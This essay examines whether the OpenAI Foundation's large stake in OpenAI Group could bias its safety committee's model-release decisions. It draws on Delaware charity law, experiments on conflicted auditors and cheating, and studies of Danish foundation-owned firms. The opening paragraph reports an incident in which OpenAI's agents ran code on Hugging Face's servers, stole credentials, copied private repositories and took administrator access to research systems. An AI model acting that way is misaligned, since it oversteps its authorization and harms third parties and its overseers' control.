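The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face harmed both that company and OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. An owner worried about the value of its shares had strong reason to prevent the intrusion into OpenAI's systems, but much less reason to prevent the one at Hugging Face, unless it expected Hugging Face to sue or customers to leave.

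A committee member's financial stake hardly matters for the very worst disasters. Christiano put the risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control of AI at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and wrote that most people could die. Such a loss of control would presumably make OpenAI's shares worthless, but a member who believes those estimates would have reason to be frightened even without owning any.

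### How much another billion matters

A $200 billion endowment that gave away $1 billion a year would last two centuries even if it earned nothing. Losing $4 billion to a delay would cut off the last four years of grants, in the 2220s. A director who thought a model was dangerous seems unlikely to approve it to protect those grants.

The model can represent this by giving each of the Foundation's dollars a lower value. Suppose the Foundation has so much money that an extra dollar in its endowment does only a tenth as much good as a dollar elsewhere. An owner that counts everything would then tolerate a risk of about 0.07% instead of 0.24%.

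Large losses also become worse relative to small ones, because they eat into money that the Foundation could use well. Economists often assume that doubling someone's wealth is worth the same to them however rich they already are. On that assumption, the highest risk that an owner thinking only of its stake would accept is

ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − L).

With d at 2% and L at 50%, this gives a limit of 2.9%, compared with 4% when every dollar counts equally. If the disaster would destroy 90% of the stake, the limit is 0.9%, compared with 2.2%. Someone who already has plenty should be less willing to risk it to avoid a small loss.

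But directors may want a large endowment for its own sake. OpenAI's lawyers told California that the goal was to make the nonprofit "one of the best-resourced and effective nonprofits in history". More money may always matter to a director who has adopted that goal.

The low spending may also be temporary. Not For Private Gain reports that the Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. It has since recruited Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of health research, to lead its work on diseases, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, to lead its work on AI resilience. With a full staff and several years to plan, they could probably find uses for far more than $1 billion a year.

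If the Foundation gave away 5% of a $200 billion stake each year, as a private foundation would have to, it would spend $10 billion a year. A permanent $4 billion loss in the stake's value would immediately cut its grants by $200 million a year. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI's first grants were "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given its resources. If the Foundation gives more, as critics like him want, its directors will have more reason to worry about the share price.

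### Whether the law lets directors count the endowment

Read plainly, the mission-only rule keeps the endowment out of safety decisions, but a director might still see the endowment as a means to the mission. Even Not For Private Gain, a critic, considers the areas the Foundation has chosen for its grants, including curing diseases, consistent with its mission.

Delaware law gives this director some support. Paragraph 5 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General says that the Foundation's directors owe duties to the Foundation itself, as well as to the mission and the public. In *Oberly*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". A director who ignored a loss of several billion dollars might wonder whether they were neglecting the duty to protect the Foundation's assets.

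The facts of *Oberly* closely resemble OpenAI's situation. The F.M. Kirby Foundation had 80% of its assets in a company called Alleghany, and the foundation's president, Fred Kirby, was also Alleghany's chairman. In 1985 the foundation swapped its Alleghany shares for shares in American Express. Delaware's Attorney General objected that the Kirbys were on both sides of the deal. The court agreed that it was a textbook conflict of interest, but upheld the swap because the terms were fair to the charity.

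Even so, the stricter reading of the mission-only rule seems right. According to OpenAI, all stockholders share proportionally in any increase in the company's value, so a delay that costs the Foundation $4 billion on a 26% stake costs the others about $11 billion. A director who counted the $4 billion and ignored the $11 billion would still lean against the delay, as an investor would, only less strongly. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that directors must consider "only the Mission".

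The rule's history supports the same conclusion. In May 2025 OpenAI told California that the new company's directors would balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as Delaware law normally requires. That month, Not For Private Gain objected that the directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the company's charter gave them one. By October the charter had the mission-only rule, and Delaware's Attorney General had made it a condition of not opposing the restructuring, according to Delaware News (2025). The states evidently wanted directors to stop weighing money against safety, which is what a director does by considering the endowment.

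*Oberly* also doesn't require directors to protect every dollar. The court was worried about actions that would jeopardise a charity's assets, and a 2% fall in the share price doesn't do that. The Kirby Foundation existed to hold investments and give away the profits, whereas OpenAI's exists to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. The OpenAI Foundation would fail at that if it protected its shares by approving a dangerous model.

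The rule still has two gaps. First, it may not bind Kolter and Christiano, because it is in the charter of OpenAI Group and they are not directors of that company. The memorandum cites section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter give a board's powers to other people, and the drafters may have relied on that section to bind them. Otherwise, the two have only their ordinary duty to the Foundation, with its reference to assets. Second, OpenAI hasn't said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, as Not For Private Gain points out. If the company treated the timing of a launch as a commercial question, it could argue that the rule didn't apply.

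The mission-only rule is harder to enforce than to interpret. Courts built the duty of loyalty largely to stop directors from enriching themselves. The Kirbys owned large blocks of Alleghany stock, but the committee's members own none of the Foundation's shares. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* notes that board members of a tax-exempt charity can't personally take a share of its earnings. If a member approved a risky model to enlarge the endowment, the charity would gain and a court would find no self-dealing. Anyone suing would have to argue that the member neglected the mission or broke the mission-only rule, and either claim needs evidence of what the member was thinking.

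Members of the public can't bring that case. In *Oberly*, the Attorney General complained that beneficiaries should not have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The Delaware Supreme Court replied that Delaware law still leaves such challenges to the Attorney General, who in effect ratifies a conflicted transaction by failing to challenge it. The Delaware Courts (2026) restated the Attorney General's responsibility in April, in a dispute over another foundation. California's Attorney General can also act, and can rely on a signed agreement.

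Other people could try to sue. Fred Kirby's siblings started the *Oberly* case after he removed them from the foundation's board, so a director who thought colleagues were breaking the rule might find a way to sue. OpenAI Group's other stockholders would have little reason to complain about a release that made them richer. Anyone who sued would face a deferential court, since the *Oberly* court said that judges "cannot second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions" by a charity's directors. This deference protects a committee that blocks a model on thin evidence as much as one that approves it.

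The rule will therefore depend mostly on the members' willingness to follow it. It may help by making mention of the share price improper in committee meetings, so that a member who wanted to raise it would have to find a safety argument instead. The memorandum also requires annual training for dual directors on their duties to the mission. OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give this training.

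### Owning shares instead of receiving donations

If the Foundation owned no stock in OpenAI Group and instead received a gift of $1 billion a year from it, the company's managers could cut the next year's gift if the committee blocked a model. The members would know when they voted that the Foundation could lose its entire income. As a stockholder, the Foundation might lose 2% of its endowment by blocking a model, and no executive can take its shares away as a punishment.

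OpenAI made a version of this argument in its letter to California. Its lawyers wrote that keeping the company under the nonprofit's direction would ensure sustained charitable funding in proportion to the company's revenues and profits. They also wrote that the nonprofit would have access to the company's technology and staff, and could remove the company's directors at any time and for any reason. They did not claim that owning shares would make it easier for the nonprofit to block a release.

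Shares protect the Foundation from the company's managers but leave it dependent on the company's success. Government bonds would protect it from the managers without that dependence, and the Foundation would keep its control and its information if it sold the shares. Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Such disagreements may be rare, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

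These rights give the Foundation an advantage over a regulator or an outside auditor, who may have to ask for information without knowing what exists. The endowment could add to that advantage by paying for the committee's own lawyers and safety testers. A testing team costing $100 million a year would use 0.05% of a $200 billion stake each year. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations.

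Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose a law requiring every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. Committee members would have inside information but no charity's endowment to protect. But directors of startups normally answer to stockholders and often own stock themselves, so the law could replace an institutional conflict of interest with a personal one.

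Weiss doubts that formal power is enough. Investors, large technology partners and founders control the money, computing power and knowledge that a startup needs, and can use them to pressure directors who have the legal right to refuse. Insiders also usually understand the product better than the outsiders who oversee it. Weiss expects that even overseers who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail.

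In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) worry, conversely, that people guarding a mission will sacrifice too much of investors' money. They name the risk after the ice cream maker, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission when Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in territories under Israeli control. The backlash contributed to Unilever losing billions of dollars in market value, according to Governance Intelligence's summary of the paper, *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026). Unilever then transferred the rights needed to keep selling there, so the board didn't end the sales either.

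Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, most of the directors left, and several prominent safety researchers later quit. Both boards were willing to cost investors a great deal of money, which is some evidence that mission-bound directors can resist commercial pressure. But neither had an endowment worth hundreds of billions of dollars to protect. If they had, they might have planned more carefully or not acted at all.

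## Experiments on judges who have a stake in the verdict

A committee member who wants to approve a model might read unclear safety evidence generously without noticing. Economists and psychologists have tested how easily this happens, mostly with people judging pollution, company accounts or jars of coins. The most realistic experiment involved professional auditors in western India whose customers chose and paid them.

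### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private firm each year to audit their emissions. The auditors visit three times, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. Some safeguards looked strict. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar dishonest auditors.

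But the plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

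The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions and randomly put about half under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The rest kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called backchecks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings matched the backchecks.

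To set the bonus, they calculated a gap for each pollutant:

gap = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of the backcheck readings.

The standard deviation measures how much readings vary, so dividing by it puts different pollutants on the same scale. The researchers averaged the gaps separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The formula's weakness was that an auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could still score close to zero, the score for a perfect match.

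Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some plants still audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, with 73% at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that range. The auditors had apparently picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

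Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the backchecks did. The new rules cut this gap by about 80%. Auditors still misreported some readings under the new rules, putting 39% of the particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under each set and found that these firms reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often under the new rules. The improvement therefore can't have come only from honest firms joining the new scheme.

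The effect of each change is harder to determine because the researchers introduced most of them together. They thought that some would fail alone. For example, a plant that could still choose its auditor would have looked for a lenient one even if a central fund paid the fee. When the accuracy bonus started a year later, the pollution that auditors reported rose sharply, but only at plants under the new rules. This suggests that the bonus helped, though the researchers had not randomised its timing.

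About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because they put less pollution into the water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. The estimate depends on a few very high readings at plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations.

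An honest audit posed the greatest risk to the plants that polluted most. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest reports reduced pollution where someone was likely to act on them. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator reformed its system in 2015 because of the experiment and now requires auditors to be assigned at random.

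OpenAI Group can't dismiss the committee as a Gujarati plant could drop its auditor. The people who test the company's models are more like those auditors, because the company employs them or chooses which outside firm to hire. The Foundation apparently has no oversight staff, so the committee presumably relies heavily on the testers' results. If the Foundation paid for its own testers, they could repeat a random sample of the company's tests, as the engineering colleges did with the auditors' tests in Gujarat.

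### Setting a role aside

An auditor who invents readings knows they are false, but people can also sincerely believe their own biased judgments. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people who have taken a side can later judge impartially.

They first gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Half the auditors read that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those hired by the investor. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the clients were imaginary and the auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing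 justice, and the consent form they signed had "bias" in its title.

The second experiment used real money and 112 members of the public, in groups of four. In each group, one person was selling a company, another was buying it, and each had an agent. The agents read about the company and advised their clients on the price. Moore and colleagues then asked each agent for a private valuation and told them to be as impartial as they could. They paid agents an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of a figure from a panel of finance and accounting professors. The professors' figure was $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million.

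Some of these agents earned a fixed $9 whatever price their client got. Others earned more if their client did well, or hoped the client would reward them afterwards. The researchers found no significant difference in bias between these groups. This is only weak evidence that the pay arrangement doesn't affect bias, because the study had about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, too few to detect a moderate effect. But the bias didn't seem to require a financial reward tied to the client's result.

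The agents knew they were biased but underestimated how much. The sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuation by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought their role had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap between the two sides' valuations.

In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a fixed fee, and there was still a gap of about $5 million. Agents who never met their clients were less biased than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). Of all the agents, 57% bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% of the valuations were.

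Like the agents on a fixed fee, the committee's members gain nothing from the Foundation's shares. The mission-only rule requires them to ignore stockholders' interests, but the agents were also told to be impartial, and were paid for managing it. If a role is enough to bias people, the dual directors are more of a worry than Kolter and Christiano, because they also help to run the company whose models they judge, and would still do so if the endowment stake were sold.

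Roles can also bias judgment in the opposite direction. The buyers' agents undervalued the company, and a member who joined the committee to prevent disasters might overestimate a model's danger. Kolter and Christiano could partly offset the dual directors' bias, though there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel exactly. The experiment may also exaggerate the problem, since its agents had just spent time helping one side in a negotiation, while a dual director's duties to the company are broader than getting it the best price.

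### Disclosing the conflict

The Foundation's stake is public knowledge. Many professions rely on disclosure to deal with conflicts of interest, on the theory that people will be more cautious about advice if they know the adviser's interests. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argued that disclosure can make the problem worse.

They asked 147 students to play a guessing game, which Cain also describes in a dissertation with the same title. Some students, the estimators, saw a jar of coins briefly from about three feet away and earned more the closer they came to its value. Others, the advisers, examined the jar closely and suggested a figure. The game had three versions. In one, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers told the estimators this in only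 one of them. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and their errors grew. However, the estimators tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. With disclosure, their average estimate was almost exactly right, even though they were further off on individual jars.

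Cain's dissertation describes a second experiment that avoids this problem. It had 261 participants and used four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when they had no conflict, $236,000 when they had an undisclosed one and $255,000 when they had to disclose it by hand on the form.

The extra exaggeration has at least two possible explanations. Advisers may expect people to discount their advice, and so inflate it to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations in later experiments.

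Other researchers have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge the disagreement but argue that those experiments often made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the point applies well to safety decisions, where an honest mistake and a biased judgement can look the same. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin jars again, with advisers who had reputations to protect. They suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients, but OpenAI's committee has no competitors.

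The committee decides rather than advises, so its members have no reason to exaggerate to offset an audience's scepticism. They could still feel licensed to favour the company, since everyone knows about the stake and the Attorneys General accepted it. Most people who might suffer from a dangerous release can't protect themselves by discounting the committee's opinion. Publishing details of the stake helps outsiders watch the committee but doesn't improve its judgement.

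The company's own risk estimates could also sway the committee. In an experiment that Cain's dissertation mentions briefly, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Their answers moved towards the suggestion, and warning them that it came from someone trying to mislead them made no detectable difference. If OpenAI Group tells the committee that a model's risk is very low, members may stay close to that estimate even if they distrust it. Having members write down their own estimate first may not solve this. Moore and colleagues had the professional auditors work out their own answer before assessing the client's accounts, and this did not significantly reduce their bias.

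### Cheating for someone else's benefit

If a committee member approves a model too readily, the extra money goes to a charity. In *Cheating more when the spoils are split*, Wiltermuth (2011) tested how much people cheat when someone else gets some or all of the proceeds.

In the most relevant of four experiments, about 260 people unscrambled words online and reported how many they had solved. They could claim payment for a word only if they had also solved every word before it. The third word was "taguan", an obscure name for a large flying squirrel, which none of 30 people had solved in an earlier test. Anyone who reported solving it was almost certainly cheating, but could then claim payment for the easier words that followed.

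| Who gained from each solved word | Share who claimed to have solved "taguan" |
|---|---|
| The player, $1 | 27% |
| The player, $2 | 22% |
| The player and a friend, $1 each | 43% |
| The player and a stranger, $1 each | 37% |
| A stranger only, $2 | 16% |

People cheated most when they shared the money and least when a stranger got all of it. Wiltermuth argues that helping someone else makes cheating feel less wrong, but that people still need a selfish reason to do it. In the same experiment, participants rated cheating as slightly less unethical when another person also benefited.

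The last row looks most like the committee's position. Its result is reassuring but comes from only 49 people, eight of whom cheated, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 29%. People may therefore cheat as often for a stranger as for themselves. A stranger in another experiment is also very different from a charity whose success a director has promised to pursue. A committee member who gained from OpenAI's success in some other way, perhaps through an outside business, would be closer to the middle rows.

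Researchers have also used dice games to test whether people lie for charity. Players roll a die in private and report the number, so researchers can't prove that any one person lied, but they can infer from too many high numbers that some did. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (Mokos, Fedor and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Lewis and colleagues in which all the money went to Cancer Research UK. Lewis and colleagues argued that people lied more for the charity than for themselves. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the committee's situation because the players kept nothing. However, it had no control group, and Lewis and colleagues compared their players with those in someone else's earlier experiment. Mokos and colleagues also cite a newer study in which people cheated less when an anonymous participant got the money than when they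 kept it.

Mokos and colleagues ran a better-controlled test and registered their main hypotheses in advance. Each player saw a number supposedly reported by a partner at another university, then rolled a die and reported the result. If the numbers matched, both won money. The partner was really a computer, which in some games reported suspiciously high numbers. For half the players, a win also earned a small donation for a charity of their choice.

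Honest players would match about 3.3 times in 20 rounds. Without the donation, the median player reported three matches, and the researchers detected no cheating. With the donation, the median was four when the partner seemed honest and five when the partner seemed dishonest. The donation made people cheat somewhat more. Because they were also winning money for themselves, the experiment is better evidence about a director who owns OpenAI shares than about one who doesn't.

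The result also casts some doubt on a finding by Weisel and Shalvi, who invented this game in 2015. They saw far more cheating when two players won together than when people played alone. Mokos and colleagues found no such increase without the charity, even with a dishonest partner. Wouda and colleagues had already repeated part of the original experiment and found a smaller effect.

Someone who cheats to benefit others may also care whether those people would approve. In three studies, Wiltermuth, Bennett and Pierce's *Doing as they would do* found that people's willingness to act unethically depended substantially on what they thought the beneficiaries' ethics were. A committee member who pictured the patients that the Foundation hopes to cure might doubt that those patients would want money obtained unethically.

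### How much of this applies to the committee

OpenAI's committee decides as a group, so experiments on group dishonesty may be relevant to it. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 experimental treatments, covering 10,923 people, in which groups could lie for profit. Members lied more when their partners did, and lying increased as a task went on. On a committee of five, one member who is lenient with the company might make the others more lenient, though a firm chair might make them stricter. Standards might also fall gradually over a long run of approvals.

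One of the 34 papers in that analysis is by Francesca Gino and colleagues. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding misconduct in some of her other papers. She denies the misconduct. Her experiment supplied only 65 of the participants, so leaving it out would hardly affect the overall results.

Leib and colleagues also found that groups lied more when the financial incentives were larger. This finding may not apply to a committee that oversees a stake worth hundreds of billions of dollars, because the sums in the experiments were tiny and at least one member of each group gained personally from the lie. The experiments don't show how people behave when billions of dollars would go to a charity. Groups lied less when the lie hurt someone outside the group. That should restrain a committee member who believes a model is dangerous, but not one who has sincerely convinced themselves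 that it's safe.

The committee makes far fewer decisions than a pollution auditor does, and can spend much longer on each. The extra time may help, but making so few decisions gives the members little chance to learn from their mistakes. In Gujarat, an engineer could go back to the same chimney and take another reading. There is no similar way to check a judgement that a model has a 0.05% chance of causing a disaster. Even if nothing goes wrong after the release, the real risk could easily have been several times higher. A second team can check the tests the committee relied on, but not the conclusion it drew from them.

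In the second experiment by Moore and colleagues, the buyers' agents valued the company about 30% below the professors' figure. Suppose a committee member underestimated a model's risk by the same proportion while trying to apply the 0.05% limit that an owner with no stake would tolerate in the earlier example. The member would approve models with a risk of up to about 0.07%. Deliberately counting the endowment had a much larger effect, raising the limit to 0.24%. But the agents had a file of information about an ordinary company. Experts' estimates of the risk from an AI model can differ by a factor of ten or more, so a committee member has far more room to choose a convenient number.

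## What studies of foundation-owned companies show

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and involved a few dollars. Charitable foundations have owned large companies for more than a century. Economists have compared these companies with others to see whether foundations are more patient owners. Most of the evidence comes from Denmark, where foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies (Hansmann and Thomsen 2018, *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*). These companies include the brewer Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy.

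### How a Danish foundation owns a company

A company's founder usually sets up the foundation near the end of their life and permanently gives it a controlling stake. The foundation's directors then mostly choose their own successors. There are exceptions, such as the Carlsberg Foundation, where the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board. The company's other shareholders can't remove the foundation's directors, and nobody can take over the company without the directors' consent. A state regulator can replace the directors for gross violations, but not for running the company badly.

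The directors gain little if the company does well. In Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, they earned about $13,000 a year on average, a third of what directors of listed Danish companies earned, and received no shares or options. Like them, the members of OpenAI's committee oversee a fortune they don't own.

A Danish foundation director who puts the company first is often following the founder's instructions, but an OpenAI Foundation director who did so even when that harmed the public would be going against the foundation's mission. The Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint maker, has a typical Danish charter. Its first purpose is to secure the company's continuation and development "on a sound business and economic basis", and it gives to charity out of the profits once it has done that.

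### Survival, debt and managers

The broadest comparison is by Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*. They followed 394 foundation-owned Danish firms from 2003 to 2012, along with about 50,000 other firms, and left out banks and other financial companies. The simple averages looked like this:

| | Foundation-owned firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
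| Share of assets paid for with owners' money rather than debt | 52% | 42% |
| Firms that closed or disappeared in a merger | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Estimated chance of surviving beyond age 40 | 30% | 10% |
| Of firms still alive at age 30, share gone by 60 | 30% | 80% |
| Score on an index of long-term behaviour (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Managers leaving per firm per year | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The foundation-owned firms were much larger, with 817 employees on average against 38, so the researchers adjusted for size, industry and profitability. They also compared the foundation-owned firms separately with large firms and with family firms. The foundation-owned firms relied less on debt in every comparison. Owners' money funded 11 percentage points more of their assets than at other firms generally, and 6 points more than at family firms. The difference in closures and mergers was clear against other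 firms generally, but against family firms it could have been due to chance.

Foundation-owned firms lost about 0.07 fewer managers a year than otherwise similar firms, or one fewer every 14 years. The last row of the table shows more departures at foundation-owned firms because those firms have more managers.

This advantage disappeared when the business did badly. After a year of losses, slightly more managers left foundation-owned firms than other loss-making firms, and the gap with family firms was wider. Thomsen and colleagues couldn't tell which managers had resigned and which had been forced out. They suggest that a family finds it hard to replace one of its own members, while a foundation board can act quickly. So a foundation may be much less patient when its company is losing money.

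The index of long-term behaviour combines nine measures from company accounts, such as whether a firm reports research spending and how much of its debt is long-term. The foundation-owned firms scored higher mainly on the financial measures. They did no better on the employee measures, and they scored lower than other large firms on investment.

Survival is an imperfect measure of patience because Thomsen and colleagues counted a firm as not surviving if another company absorbed it. Many Danish foundations have charters that direct them to keep the company, so their firms would survive longer by this measure even if the directors were no more patient than anyone else.

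OpenAI also differs from these firms in how it pays for its growth. Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies that can finance much of their expansion themselves. A Danish foundation whose company has steady profits and little debt can ignore impatient investors because the company doesn't need their money. OpenAI spends far more than it earns and depends on outside investors for the difference.

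The research has its own conflict of interest. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in a *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the project, which the original article had left out. There is little room for bias in the figures on debt and closures, which come from official accounts and registers, but there is more room for it in the choice of what counts as "long-termism".

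### Profits and separate boards

Hansmann and Thomsen report that earlier studies found foundation-owned companies in Denmark earned about the same return as other companies, with smaller swings from year to year. They might have been expected to be run badly, because their owners can't be removed and gain nothing from profits.

They are cautious about this result because foreign buyers often take over the most profitable of the other companies, which then drop out of the comparison. Foundations with limited capital may also invest only in their best opportunities, which raises the average return without maximising profit. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* found that foundation-owned firms performed somewhat worse financially than similar family firms.

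Hansmann and Thomsen then looked at why some foundations have more profitable companies than others. They studied 110 Danish foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008 and gave each company a point for every feature that separated it from its foundation, such as a separate office, outside shareholders, or no more than two directors who sat on both boards. Each extra point was associated with about 1.1 percentage points more annual profit as a share of assets, which averaged 5%.

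Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, compared with 3.8% for the rest. Companies did best with a small overlap, typically one or two people on a foundation board of six. Those with no shared directors did worse, perhaps because their foundations knew too little about them.

By this measure OpenAI would get no point for board separation, because at least four directors sit on both the foundation's board and the company's. Kolter's and Christiano's roles as observers are closer to what worked in Denmark.

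It is hard to know whether separate boards caused the higher profits, because profitable companies can more easily afford separate offices and outside directors. Hansmann and Thomsen checked this using 1998 data and found that a company's separation score that year predicted its later profits, but its profits that year did not predict a higher score later. This supports their view that separation raises profits, but doesn't rule out that some lasting difference between the companies explains both. The effect was no longer significant when they compared each company only with itself over time, but this was a weak test because the scores had barely changed in five years.

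The result is also based on profit as the measure of success. Hansmann and Thomsen think separation may work by making directors feel like the company's real owners, with an owner's interest in its earnings. That kind of independence would not necessarily make anyone more willing to block a product, though a more independent board might question managers' optimism about safety as well as about sales.

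They also expected a general charitable purpose to raise profits, because directors would see the profits as paying for good works. "In effect, such foundations have a profit motive," they wrote. The worry about the OpenAI Foundation is similar. In their data, though, a charitable purpose had no significant independent link with profit.

Some foundation directors have evidently cared more about building up wealth than giving it away. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) cites a 1982 Danish government survey in which 64% of these foundations had made no distributions that year. Foundations had put 78% of their income into strengthening their finances. Denmark passed a law in 1984, and its regulator now makes foundations pay out reasonable amounts. The survey counts against the reassuring idea that directors with more money than they can spend will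 stop caring about gaining more.

### Founders who wanted their companies to last

Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of foundation ownership from the reasons for choosing it. A founder who gives a company to a foundation usually wants it to outlive them. They may have avoided debt and kept their managers for decades before the gift, and their successors might have continued to do so under any owner.

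The survival figures are also skewed because founders typically give the company to a foundation about 30 years after starting it, so companies that fail early never become foundation-owned. The comparison of firms that had already reached age 30 accounts for this, and the survival gap there is still very large. It could still partly reflect founders giving away only companies they expect to last.

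Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that a good start fully explains the results. The companies in their sample had belonged to foundations for about four decades on average, and a badly governed company would probably have lost its early advantage by then. This argument is fair for profits but less convincing for caution with debt, because a founder can write that caution into the charter or pass it on through the directors they choose.

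The best test of foundation ownership would be to study companies that foundations came to own without a founder choosing it. Danish savings banks are a rough example. A 1988 law let these customer-owned banks become ordinary companies controlled by new foundations. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for not supervising the banks properly.

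Many banks with other owners also failed in that crisis, so the foundations may not have made things worse. But they did not reliably prevent reckless lending, and a failed bank hurts people who own no shares in it. The two main Danish studies exclude financial companies, so their averages don't include these failures.

Until 2011, Danish law required most directors of a savings bank's foundation to also sit on the bank's board. Parliament then reversed this rule and barred the bank's chair from also chairing the foundation. Most directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the company's board, and both boards have the same chair, which is the arrangement Denmark abandoned for these banks. The committee is a partial exception because it has its own chair.

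OpenAI is not quite like either the founders' companies or the banks, because its nonprofit came before the business and the people who designed its current structure were trying to raise money as well as protect a mission.

### The Hershey Trust and the 1969 law

The main American study, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008), is about the Hershey Company. The Milton Hershey School Trust, which pays for a school for children in need, has controlled the company for nearly a century. In July 2002 the trustees announced that they would sell their controlling stake and spread the money over other investments. Klick and Sitkoff report that Hershey's shares rose 25% on the news, from $62.50 to $78.30.

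Pennsylvania's Attorney General, who was running for governor, objected that a sale would hurt the local community and obtained a temporary court order against it. The trustees soon abandoned the sale, and the shares fell to $65.00.

Klick and Sitkoff used an event study, which estimates how a share price would have moved without a piece of news and treats the rest of the movement as the effect of that news. They concluded that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth. In their view, investors had expected the company to be worth more without the Trust in control.

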